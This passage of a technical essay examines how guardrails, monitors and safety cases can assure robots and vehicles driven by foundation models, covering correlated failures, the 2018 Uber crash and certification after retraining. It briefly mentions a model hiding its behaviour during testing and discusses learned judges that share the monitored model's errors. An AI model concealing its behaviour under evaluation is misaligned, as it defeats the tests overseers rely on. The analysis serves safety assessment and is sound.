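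When Google DeepMind introduced its Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it divided the work differently, leaving collision avoidance, limits on contact force and the stability of walking robots to conventional controllers specific to each robot. Its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, connects to those controllers and assesses whether an action is safe in its context. This is the kind of learned check that could flag the bowl on the stove. The conventional controllers can carry an integrity level for the physical hazards, but no certifiable component backs up the learned check for hazards that depend on what an action means.

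## Testing whether the guardrail removes uncertainty or moves it

A guardrail removes uncertainty if an assessor needs to find out less about the learned model because of it. It only moves uncertainty if the assessor must still answer the same question about another part of the system, such as the cameras the guardrail relies on. In the running example, the model issues one unsafe command per 100 hours and the target is one dangerous failure per million hours, so the guardrail can miss at most one in 10,000 unsafe commands. Whether it can do so depends largely on how often it fails at the same moment as the model.

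### A guardrail that might be perfect

The most favourable argument comes from nuclear power. The British reactor Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim it has no faults, so the requirement was only that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out what an assessor can claim for such a pair.

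They call a component perfect if it would never fail critically, however long it operated. Let p_A be the probability that the complex component fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The system can fail only if the complex component fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect component misses everything the other one gets wrong. This gives

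P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Engineers normally can't multiply failure probabilities this way, because two components often fail on the same demand. They can here because imperfection is a fixed fact about the simple component's design, and knowing that it has a flaw somewhere doesn't help predict whether the complex component will fail on the next demand.

The same reasoning works for a monitor that watches a system in continuous operation, with a failure rate in place of p_A. In the running example,

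(1/100) × p_B ≤ 1/1,000,000, so p_B ≤ 1/10,000

This is the same number as before, but it means something different. Engineers need 30,000 test commands that resemble the model's real mistakes to show that a guardrail misses fewer than one unsafe command in 10,000. Claiming that the guardrail is probably perfect instead requires a specification, a proof and thorough testing, none of which depends on which mistakes the model makes. This suits a foundation model well, because nobody can list its mistakes and each retraining may change them. After retraining, the developer only has to re-estimate how often the model errs.

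The example needs a probability of imperfection of 1 in 10,000, the lowest in the range that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible for highly assured software (1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000). With a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, ten times the target rate. These probabilities also describe an assessor's beliefs, not a frequency. If the guardrail has a flaw, every machine in the fleet has it.

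Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that an assessor's beliefs about the two components can depend on each other. An assessor who sees the model fail in testing may wonder whether the company understood the requirements, and so trust the guardrail less too. Littlewood and Povyakalo proposed a cautious rule for such cases: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that the model errs at most once in 100 hours, and 90% confident that p_B is below 1 in 10,000, can be 85% confident that the machine meets the target.

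The argument has three conditions. The guardrail has to be simple enough for a believable claim of perfection, it must share very little with the model, and the property it checks has to be the right one. For anything the two components share, such as a sensor, Littlewood and Rushby add a term M₁ to the bound:

dangerous failure rate ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B

Here F_A is the model's failure rate and P_B the probability that the guardrail is imperfect, both leaving out the shared parts.

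A learned guardrail does not meet the simplicity condition. A guardrail network that gets 99.99% of its test images right has known failures, so its probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound is no better than the failure rate of the model it guards. A perfect test score would not help much either, because there is no complete specification to verify the weights against. A learned guardrail may still be useful, but the developer has to calculate its benefit in the same way as for any other pair of imperfect components.

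### Why imperfect components fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained for NASA why programs tend to fail together even when their authors never communicate. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Consider all the programs that people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

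P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the failures were independent, the probability would be the squared mean alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in 1,000. If everybody were equally hard to see, both would miss one person in a million. But suppose the detectors always detect 99% of people, and each misses one in ten of the other 1%, who wear dark coats at dusk. Each detector still misses one person in 1,000, but both miss one person in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

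Adding detectors and letting them vote can make failure more likely. On an input where each detector has a 60% chance of failing, a majority of three fails 65% of the time and a majority of five fails 68%.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to components that engineers build by different methods. The extra term is then the covariance between how hard an input is for one component and how hard it is for the other, and it can be negative. If a camera misses people only in glare, a radar misses them only beside metal fences, and the two conditions never coincide, the pair never misses anybody, which is better than two independent components would do. A different kind of sensor therefore probably helps a guardrail more than a different supplier does.

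Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and each of the 27 succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 cases. More than one failed on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed together.

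Some mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other problems. They conclude that a calculation based on independence can make redundancy look much better than it is, not that redundancy is useless.

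### How often language models make the same mistake

Companies that use a second learned model as a judge face the same question, and recent measurements suggest the same answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third for guessing. On another collection they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. But accurate models also shared more mistakes than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

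When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A judge that shares a robot model's misconception would likewise approve an unsafe command based on it.

A safety calculation requires the rate at which models fail together, and agreement among their wrong answers does not show that rate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could lie between 3% and 8%, and any mistakes in the answer key would inflate the measured rate. Still, Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails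 together, so an assessor would have to measure that rate directly for a panel of judges.

Voting also gave disappointing results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer.

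Mixing models helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews experiments on software that language models wrote. In one, voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models improved reliability by less than half of what would be expected if their failures were independent. The paper adds, however, that different models cannot correct an error in the specification they all received.

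A developer who wants a judge that fails differently from the model it checks needs a way to choose one. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed pairs of answers from 38 models with ordinary compression software. If two texts compress better together than separately, they share patterns. The pairs of models that differed most by this measure shared fewer mistakes on ten other benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, shared error fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The measure could help a developer rule out bad pairings, but even the least similar pairs shared mistakes more often than chance would explain.

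These experiments make it unreasonable to assume that two models make errors independently just because they have different suppliers. But all the experiments used text, so they don't show how often a robot's model and its judge would overlook the same person.

### When the guardrail shares the model's perception

A guardrail can have proven code and still fail together with the model if both see the world through the same camera or network. Suppose that 5% of the model's unsafe commands come from a perception error that the guardrail shares, and that the guardrail misses half of those. Even if it catches every other unsafe command, the dangerous failure rate is

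(1/100) × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 per 10,000 hours

This rate is 250 times the target, or one dangerous failure a year for a machine that runs 4,000 hours a year. In Littlewood and Rushby's bound, these failures count toward the term M₁, and more verification of the guardrail's code reduces only the other term.

An ordinary test could easily overlook the problem, because the guardrail may stop all 30,000 unsafe commands that engineers inject on a test rig while the cameras are working well. The engineers need cases in which the model misperceived the scene. If the whole budget were available for these cases, the guardrail would be allowed to miss one in 500 of them, and showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit would take 1,500 cases without a miss. One machine produces about two such cases a year, so a fleet of 1,000 would need nine months. The engineers would also need an independent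 record of each scene, for example from a laser scanner, to know that the model was wrong.

The effect of shared perception depends on how often perception fails. In the simulations in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), the driving policy and its safety monitors could fail 100 to 1,000 times as often after a perception failure as after a correct detection. This had a limited effect on accidents because perception failures were rare. However, the rates were assumptions, and for a foundation model, the developer would have to prove that perception failures are rare.

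Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, they argue that any system needs an accurate model of its world to act well, and that, from a dependability perspective, nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model built by learned perception. On this view, a guardrail that uses learned perception has the same problem as the system it guards.

Designs that deliberately share perception with the safety layer need close attention. *Synergistic Simplex* feeds some learned outputs into that layer. Its formal safety proof assumes that the safety layer never produces a fault within its verified domain, and that the learned outputs the layer uses are independent of the function it protects. Its example is lane detection and obstacle detection, which use the same sensors but not each other's results. An error therefore can't pass from one to the other,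 but low sun that blinds the camera could still defeat both at once, so an assessor would still have to measure joint failures.

The safe-distance rule is similarly vulnerable, although its mathematics is correct. With both cars at 20 m/s, the rule required a gap of 40.4 metres. If the guardrail overestimates the front car's speed by 3 m/s, it calculates

d = 65.4 − 23² / (2 × 8) ≈ 32.3 metres

and permits a gap eight metres too short. If the front car then brakes as hard as the rule allows for, and the car behind reacts as slowly as the rule allows, it hits the front car at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. The theorem has not failed, since it only covers correct speeds.

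The developer could subtract 3 m/s from every measured speed as a margin. The required gap would then be 47.3 metres when the measurement is right, so the car would follow less closely. Someone would still have to show that the error never exceeds 3 m/s. The margin replaces a question about everything the model might do with a question about one measurement, which is progress if the sensor's errors are well understood.

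### Other places where uncertainty can go

| Place | Sign of trouble | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The guardrail uses the model's cameras, network or training labels | Replay scenes that the model perceived wrongly and count how many the guardrail also gets wrong |
| The written rule | Near misses occur without any violation of the rule, or violations occur in harmless situations | Compare the rule's results with an independent review of recorded incidents |
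| Switching time | The guardrail acts with less time left than the fallback needs | Inject unsafe commands at the worst moment and under full computing load, and time the response up to actual braking |
| The fallback | Engineers have tried the fallback only from easy starting points | Start it from the most difficult states that the guardrail permits |
| False interventions | Developers delay, mute or switch off the guardrail | Run the guardrail in normal service without control of the machine and count its needless alarms |

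A monitor can work as its designers intended and still fail because the written rule is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. As the pilots tried to recover, a monitor was checking whether one of the aircraft's data connections had failed. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the connection, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while.

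For this reason, Littlewood and Rushby do not call the rule itself "perfect". A rule is a model of the outside world and may fit some situations better than others, so engineers have to estimate how reliably it identifies danger. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking rules directly from the claims in the safety case instead of from detailed software requirements, because the error is often in the requirements.

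The rule has to allow for delays. If heavy computing load raises the response time in the safe-distance example from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, the required gap grows from 40.4 to 50 metres. A guardrail that still uses 0.5 seconds will trigger too late, and tests on an otherwise idle computer will not reveal this.

The fallback's failures count towards the same budget. If the fallback fails to prevent harm once in 1,000 attempts, the machine has a dangerous failure every 100,000 hours, which is ten times the target rate, even if the guardrail detects every unsafe command.

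False interventions are the least obvious place a guardrail can move uncertainty to, because they seem like a mere inconvenience. Littlewood and Rushby calculate their risk separately and conclude that a needless intervention must either be extremely unlikely or have mild consequences. Developers may respond to false alarms by restricting the guardrail. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on the way from Hong Kong to London because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and with less risk of false alarms.

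### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving system, a conventional pipeline. But the crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is relevant to any design in which one safety system monitors another.

The car had a guardrail, Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's developmental driving software switched it off whenever it took control. The companies said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misinterpret the other's signals. They also said the brake unit had no way to decide which system had priority if both sent braking commands.

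Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movements each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. By design, it then only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

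In practice, the fallback was the human operator, but Uber's system didn't alert her when it began to suppress braking. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB testified to the US Senate that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of redundancy.

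Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This is encouraging evidence for an independent guardrail, but Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also going about 43 mph, the highest speed the pedestrian function was designed for.

Both technical conflicts were solvable. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed priority rules with Volvo, so Volvo's braking stayed active when tests resumed. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was driving at no more than 25 mph. NTSB's account suggests a test for any car or robot with two safety systems. Engineers should run both at full power, trigger a different command from each at the same moment, and check which command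 reaches the brakes.

### Guardrails for robots that follow language

The main difficulty with robots controlled by a language model is turning a written rule into something a program can check. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) proposes a two-part guardrail called RoboGuard. A safety reasoning module interprets the designer's written rules for the robot's current surroundings, and a control synthesis module then produces a plan that satisfies the rules. The guardrail should work with different language models and leave the robot as capable as before in normal use.

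This division is useful to an assessor. Engineers might be able to specify and verify the control synthesis module, which could then have a small probability of imperfection. They can't do so for the reasoning module. If the rule is to keep flammable things away from heat, and the reasoning module does not recognise that the bowl is plastic or that the stove is hot, the synthesis module will correctly produce a plan for the wrong restrictions. RoboGuard thus confines the uncertainty to a smaller component but does not remove it.

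To measure the benefit of such a guardrail, engineers need to run the robot on the same tasks with and without it. They should count both the unsafe actions it misses and the safe ones it blocks. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this approach to perception in cars, scoring a detector and its monitor as one system on data that is new to the monitor. By the paper's standard, a good monitor makes the system safer without making it less available.

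A guardrail that does well in a trial may still fall far short of what a standard requires. Suppose it stops 97 of every 100 unsafe plans. If the robot makes one unsafe plan per 100 hours, the guardrail extends the average time between dangerous failures from 100 hours to about 3,300. That may be enough for research robots, but the guardrail misses 300 times as many unsafe plans as the SIL 2 budget allows. The trial would also have to use the kinds of requests and rooms that the robot encounters in service, since the guardrail may catch obvious dangers much more reliably than unusual ones.

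### Assuring the architecture or the whole system

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have made the most systematic case for guardrails. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) applies the classical principles for assuring critical computer systems to AI, so that assurance comes mainly from the architecture around the learned component. In a position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue that it should shift back.

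Bloomfield and Rushby's position fits the difficulty of applying IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 to learned weights, and it lets a developer change the model without repeating the entire safety argument. Its weak point is perception, as they acknowledge in their paper on models. Most guardrails in a car depend on locating other people, which usually requires machine learning.

Others prefer to make their central claim about the complete system. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, the top-level claim is that the system must achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, within its defined scope and throughout its life. The framework suggests a reply to Bloomfield and Rushby, though it was not written as one. A guardrail protects only against the hazards in its rules, while users need the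 machine to do the right thing. For example, a safe-distance rule does not protect a child hidden between parked cars.

Evidence about the whole system also has the statistical advantage of including failures from common causes that nobody identified. If a car and its guardrail both fail to detect a person in a dark coat, the resulting crash appears in the fleet's record. An analyst arguing from the system's architecture can account for that common cause only after identifying it. But the guardrail was meant to avoid having to build up such a record again for each new version.

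Systems engineering also considers the complete machine, so the disagreement is only about how much of the safety argument may rest on the learned model. The answer can differ between hazards in the same machine. If a forklift is approaching a person in plain view, a laser scanner and a stopping rule can provide nearly all of the argument. Neither helps if a robot might mix two cleaning products, so the developer needs evidence about the model's own judgement.

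### When a guardrail makes certification easier

An assessor can therefore judge a guardrail separately for each hazard. It makes certification easier if the developer can show the following:

- **The rule covers the hazard.** If the machine obeys the rule, the accident does not happen, whatever the model commands.
- **The guardrail perceives the danger by itself.** It has its own sensors and software, and engineers have measured how it performs when the model's perception is wrong.
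- **Engineers can verify the part that decides.** A learned judge may add a stop, but it may not cancel one.
- **The fallback works in time.** It can reach a safe state from every situation the guardrail permits, including all delays and poor conditions such as a wet floor.
- **False interventions are rare and harmless.** Nobody has a reason to mute the guardrail, and it does not conflict with other safety systems.
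- **The argument survives retraining.** The developer can replace the model after checking how often it makes demands on the guardrail, or can show that the guardrail is adequate at any demand rate.

A slow warehouse robot with a certified laser scanner can meet these criteria for collisions with people its scanner can see. A car in town may meet them for a visible obstacle straight ahead, but not for a child hidden behind a van. A household robot can meet them for limits on its speed and force, but if it has to judge whether an object is safe to heat, it fails the first criterion because nobody has a complete rule for that. The developer then has to either narrow the robot's task, for instance to heating a fixed list of pans, or assure the model itself for that hazard.

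## Writing the safety case, having it assessed and keeping it valid

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A machine may rely on its guardrail for some hazards and on its model for others, so the developer's safety case has to combine the evidence about both. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator sets goals and the developer argues that the system meets them, which suits technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

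Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Writing one can also become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. A safety case's value depends a lot on whether its author looks for reasons the argument might be wrong.

### A short safety case for a shuttle

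Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle. A foundation model drives it, using cameras and a fixed prompt. A guardrail with its own lidar and radar can brake the shuttle, and remote staff answer questions it sends them. The top claim might be: "The shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers without a driver on the mapped streets of one town district, in daylight, at up to 30 km/h."

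*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under certain constraints. A company that can't describe its model's pretraining data should probably make only constrained claims, because it has no basis for saying how the model behaves outside those constraints.

| Topic | Subclaim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
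|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | The company has found the hazards that matter | Hazard analysis, searches for triggering conditions, months of supervised driving | The shuttle may do something dangerous that no rule forbids, such as passing a stopped school bus |
| Visible obstacles | The guardrail stops the shuttle before it hits anything in plain view, whatever the model commands | Specification, proof of the braking rule, track tests on wet roads | The lidar and radar may both miss somebody lying in the road |
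| Independence | The guardrail rarely fails at the same moment as the model | Separate sensors and software, replays of 1,500 scenes that the model misperceived | All the scenes come from one summer, so none has snow or low winter sun |
| Hidden people | The model slows down where somebody might step out | 1,500 staged encounters with dummies | The model may respond differently to a real child |
| Stopping | The shuttle can stop anywhere on its route without creating a new danger | Route survey, trial stops | A needless stop may block a fire engine |
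| Remote staff | Wrong answers from remote staff do not lead to harm | Tests of the staff's screens, measured error rates | The shuttle may trust a wrong answer over its own sensors |
| Current software | The evidence applies to the installed version | Version records, regression tests, monitoring | Retraining may have changed a behaviour that no test covers |

The author can answer a doubt with more evidence or a better design, or record it as a risk the company accepts. One such doubt concerns the subclaim about hidden people. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for the guardrail, the shuttle needs 7.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h. If a child steps out 4 metres ahead, the shuttle can stop in time only if it is already travelling at about 20 km/h or less.

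Suppose this happens once in 2,000 hours and the author allows one resulting collision per million hours. The model can then fail to slow down in at most one in 500 such encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 1,500 staged encounters without a failure, which the company would have to repeat for every new set of weights. Alternatively, the guardrail could cap the speed at 20 km/h on every street with parked cars. The subclaim would then no longer depend on the model, but passengers would have a slower ride.

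The overall claim holds only if all seven subclaims are true. If the doubts about each are cautiously added together, 98% confidence in every subclaim gives only 86% confidence in the whole. Reaching 95% overall would require more than 99% confidence in each, which is hard to reach with evidence from staged encounters and route surveys.

Reviewers may also disagree about which doubts are serious. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 doubts that a language model had raised about safety cases for an adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The experts scored how well each doubt identified the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. When scoring the reasons in the cruise-control case, they gave the same score to 42 of 75 doubts, about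 as many as expected by chance. The highest agreement in any comparison was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This measure is harsh when most scores are the same, as they were here. Even so, an author would benefit from agreeing with the assessor beforehand on what evidence would settle each doubt.

### Splitting the argument when the model cannot be split

The shuttle's safety case is divided by topic because nobody can divide it by parts of the model. The main methods for writing safety cases differ in what they use in place of a division by parts.

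UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, mainly lists the topics a safety case has to address, including machine learning, maintenance and people's interaction with the vehicle. It leaves the design to the developer, so it allows a model that can't be split into separate parts, but the safety case's author still has to find an argument that the model is safe. The list is most useful for noticing a missing topic, such as the remote staff.

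The University of York has published two methods that work together. SACE covers the whole system. With it, the author argues that the system is safe both inside and outside its intended operating conditions, and derives safety requirements from each hazardous scenario. SACE suits the shuttle well because the author can treat the model as a single unit and include the guardrail in the argument for safety. Habli and colleagues note that a monitor may reduce what the author has to prove about the model.

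AMLAS takes the requirements that remain for the model and argues that the model meets them. It treats the model as a unit and divides the argument into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In one medical example, a learned system recommended sudden large changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. Developers guided by AMLAS reduced the figure to 8% by changing the inputs and adding a training penalty for sudden large dose changes.

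That system had a single purpose, and its developers controlled the training. A company that buys a foundation model can add such a penalty only during fine-tuning, where it may alter other behaviours. AMLAS also requires the author to justify that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, which the buyer can't do for pretraining data it has never seen.

The BIG argument, also from York, combines these methods under a wider ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. It has one module for models with a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models, with an optional link between them. The shuttle's fine-tuned model would go in the first module and its base model in the second.

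The general-purpose module mostly addresses other dangers. It is an argument that each dangerous capability, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon, is either too weak to cause unacceptable outcomes or under control. This provides little evidence of whether a shuttle slows down for a child. However, one such capability, hiding behaviour during testing, does matter here because it would undermine the staged encounters. Habli and colleagues add that research on such arguments is at an early stage and has yet to receive independent scrutiny. The BIG argument thus includes a place for evidence about pretraining, but whoever writes the safety case still has to obtain that evidence.

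### Assurance 2.0 and Wayve's driving system

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 concentrates on the quality of the reasoning. Authors record doubts, called defeaters, as part of the argument, and add side claims to justify individual steps. They aim to be confident enough in the conclusion that no credible new information would change their judgment. The method doesn't prescribe how to divide the argument.

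*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by researchers at the University of Warwick and a safety engineer at Wayve, proposes dividing the safety argument into requirements, testing and operation, and then into 15 stages of work. The argument for each stage covers the people, tools, methods, materials and organisational environment, along with a measurement of each. This produces at least 150 subcases, which the researchers manage in spreadsheets. The paper applies the framework to Wayve's AV2.0, which uses a single neural network for all driving tasks.

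The published example contains three of the 15 worksheets. In the worksheet about the staff who do the testing, the evidence is résumés and reports confirming that each person is qualified. The worksheet about methods used after deployment relies on documents that describe the methods and on audits of those documents. The third covers the requirements and the training data, for which it includes a scoring report.

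This evidence can show that a company works carefully, and much of it remains valid after retraining, but none of the published evidence shows how the car drives. The framework replaces the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and adds a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. For a foundation model, most of the difficulty is in supporting that side claim, because developers choose the model to handle situations that nobody specified. The researchers consider their current measures, which are qualitative, insufficient for complex evidence.

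Another way to divide the argument is by instruction and driving situation. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) do this for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model for driving. They use two patterns to argue that the model rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones in nine situations, such as overtaking, turning at an intersection and reversing. They have to judge each instruction in its situation because "reverse" may be harmless in an empty street but deadly with a pedestrian behind the car.

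This division is based on behaviour that testers can observe, so it doesn't require the network to have any particular internal structure. However, the case covers only a car with one camera in the CARLA simulator. A short list of situations also doesn't limit how passengers might phrase an instruction. The shuttle's fixed prompt avoids the phrasing problem.

### What a certificate covers

An assessor can certify many things about a vehicle without making any statement about how its model behaves.

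| Subject | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The D45-SE processor, certified to ASIL D | The processor detects random faults in its cores | Whether the weights produce a safe trajectory |
| Operating system | An operating system certified to ASIL D | Other software cannot corrupt the braking software | Whether the braking software detects every pedestrian |
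| Development process | Mobileye's process for developing emergency braking | The company looks for hazards and deals with them systematically | How often the braking function fails |
| Function | A protective stop certified to SIL 2 | The stop meets its target in the stated conditions | Hazards that stopping does not prevent |

To be testable, a statement about the model's behaviour would have to name the version of the weights, the operating conditions, the dangerous event and a limit on how often that event occurs.

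Mobileye's certificate illustrates the difference. On 22 October 2026 the testing company TÜV SÜD issued Mobileye its first certificate of this kind for automatic emergency braking. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that the audit confirmed the development process complies with ISO 21448. The audit covered how Mobileye identifies, assesses and reduces risks, including those from the limits of its sensors. Mobileye's chief safety officer said the auditors had examined reproducible processes, systematic risk assessment and clearly defined responsibilities.

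This is useful evidence for the subclaim about hazards, because a company without such a process would probably overlook more of them. It doesn't establish how many pedestrians the system misses, since two companies could follow the same process and end up with very different products.

### How independent the assessor is

IEC 61508 requires assessors to be more independent as the integrity level rises. A separate person can assess a SIL 1 function, but a separate organisation must assess a SIL 4 function. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 requires an assessor who is independent of the responsible department's management, resources and release authority, but who may work for the same company.

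An outside assessor usually still depends on the developer for payment and information. With a foundation model, the dependence for information is the bigger problem. If the supplier withholds the pretraining data and the developer chooses the test scenes, the assessor can do little more than check whether the developer's reasoning is consistent. The assessment would be stronger if the assessor chose some of the scenes and kept them secret until the test.

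Suppliers sometimes act as inspectors too. NVIDIA (2026) markets Halos as a safety system of hardware, software, tools and models, and also runs a Halos inspection programme for companies that build on its platform. NVIDIA knows the platform well, so its inspectors may find integration faults that others would miss, but it also has a commercial interest in those companies' products succeeding. An author can cite such an inspection in the safety case as evidence that a component works with the platform, and have an assessor without that interest judge the complete vehicle.

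### What new weights invalidate

If the company loads new weights into the shuttle, the subclaim about visible obstacles remains valid as long as its evidence doesn't rely on assumptions about the model. The evidence about hidden people is no longer valid, so the company has to repeat the 1,500 encounters or show why the old results still apply.

The evidence for independence is partly out of date because the new model will misperceive different scenes, and the guardrail's record on the old scenes may not predict its performance on the new ones. Collecting 1,500 suitable scenes could take a large fleet months, so a company that retrains every few weeks would never collect enough before the next retraining. It would have to find the scenes in simulation or staged trials, or design the guardrail so that the safety case needs no such figure. The remote staff may also receive different questions,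 or the same questions at worse moments.

Regression testing means running the old tests again to check that an update hasn't broken anything. The assessor needs to see the new failures, because total scores can hide them. Suppose the old model fails 100 of 10,000 recorded scenes and the new one fails 80. The new model may have fixed 80 of the old failures and introduced 60 new ones, which may all involve cyclists at night. Even a perfect result covers only the recorded scenes, where other road users can't react to what the new model does.

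For changes after deployment, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* lists an impact assessment, regression tests, renewed verification and validation, version control and an updated safety case. The impact assessment is the hardest step for a foundation model, because retraining may have changed any behaviour.

### Drift and monitoring

Evidence can also become outdated even if the weights stay the same, for example when a school opens on the shuttle's route. The company therefore has to monitor whether each subclaim is still true.

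An operator can't just count the model's mistakes, because a vehicle in service has no record of the right answers. Habli and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult to measure an image classifier's performance while it runs. It is better to choose something that other equipment can measure. For the subclaim about hidden people, the guardrail's lidar could count how often the shuttle passes a parked van at more than 20 km/h. UL 4600 calls such measures safety performance indicators.

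Suppose the fleet did this twice a month on average during the trials. If nothing had changed, only about one month in 220 would have seven or more cases. Seven cases in a month would therefore be a good reason to restrict the shuttles and investigate, even if nobody had been hurt. The company should choose that threshold in advance, when it has no commercial reason to explain away a bad month.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

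Repeating the full assessment for every update would discourage companies from fixing known problems. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

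A plan for the shuttle might allow retraining on new images from the same district, provided the sensors, prompt and speed limit stayed the same. Before each release, the company would repeat the 1,500 encounters and explain every new failure in the regression tests. It would then update a tenth of the fleet before the rest, and restore the old weights if an indicator crossed its threshold. A different base model or a move to another town would be outside the plan and need a new assessment.

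Such a plan works best when the developer can predict what a change will affect. For a foundation model, the plan can limit the training data and the permitted uses, but not the side effects of retraining. An assessor should therefore approve it more readily for a vehicle whose guardrail covers the most serious hazards. Without that guardrail, the plan relies on tests to find side effects that nobody predicted.

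### Waymo and the school buses

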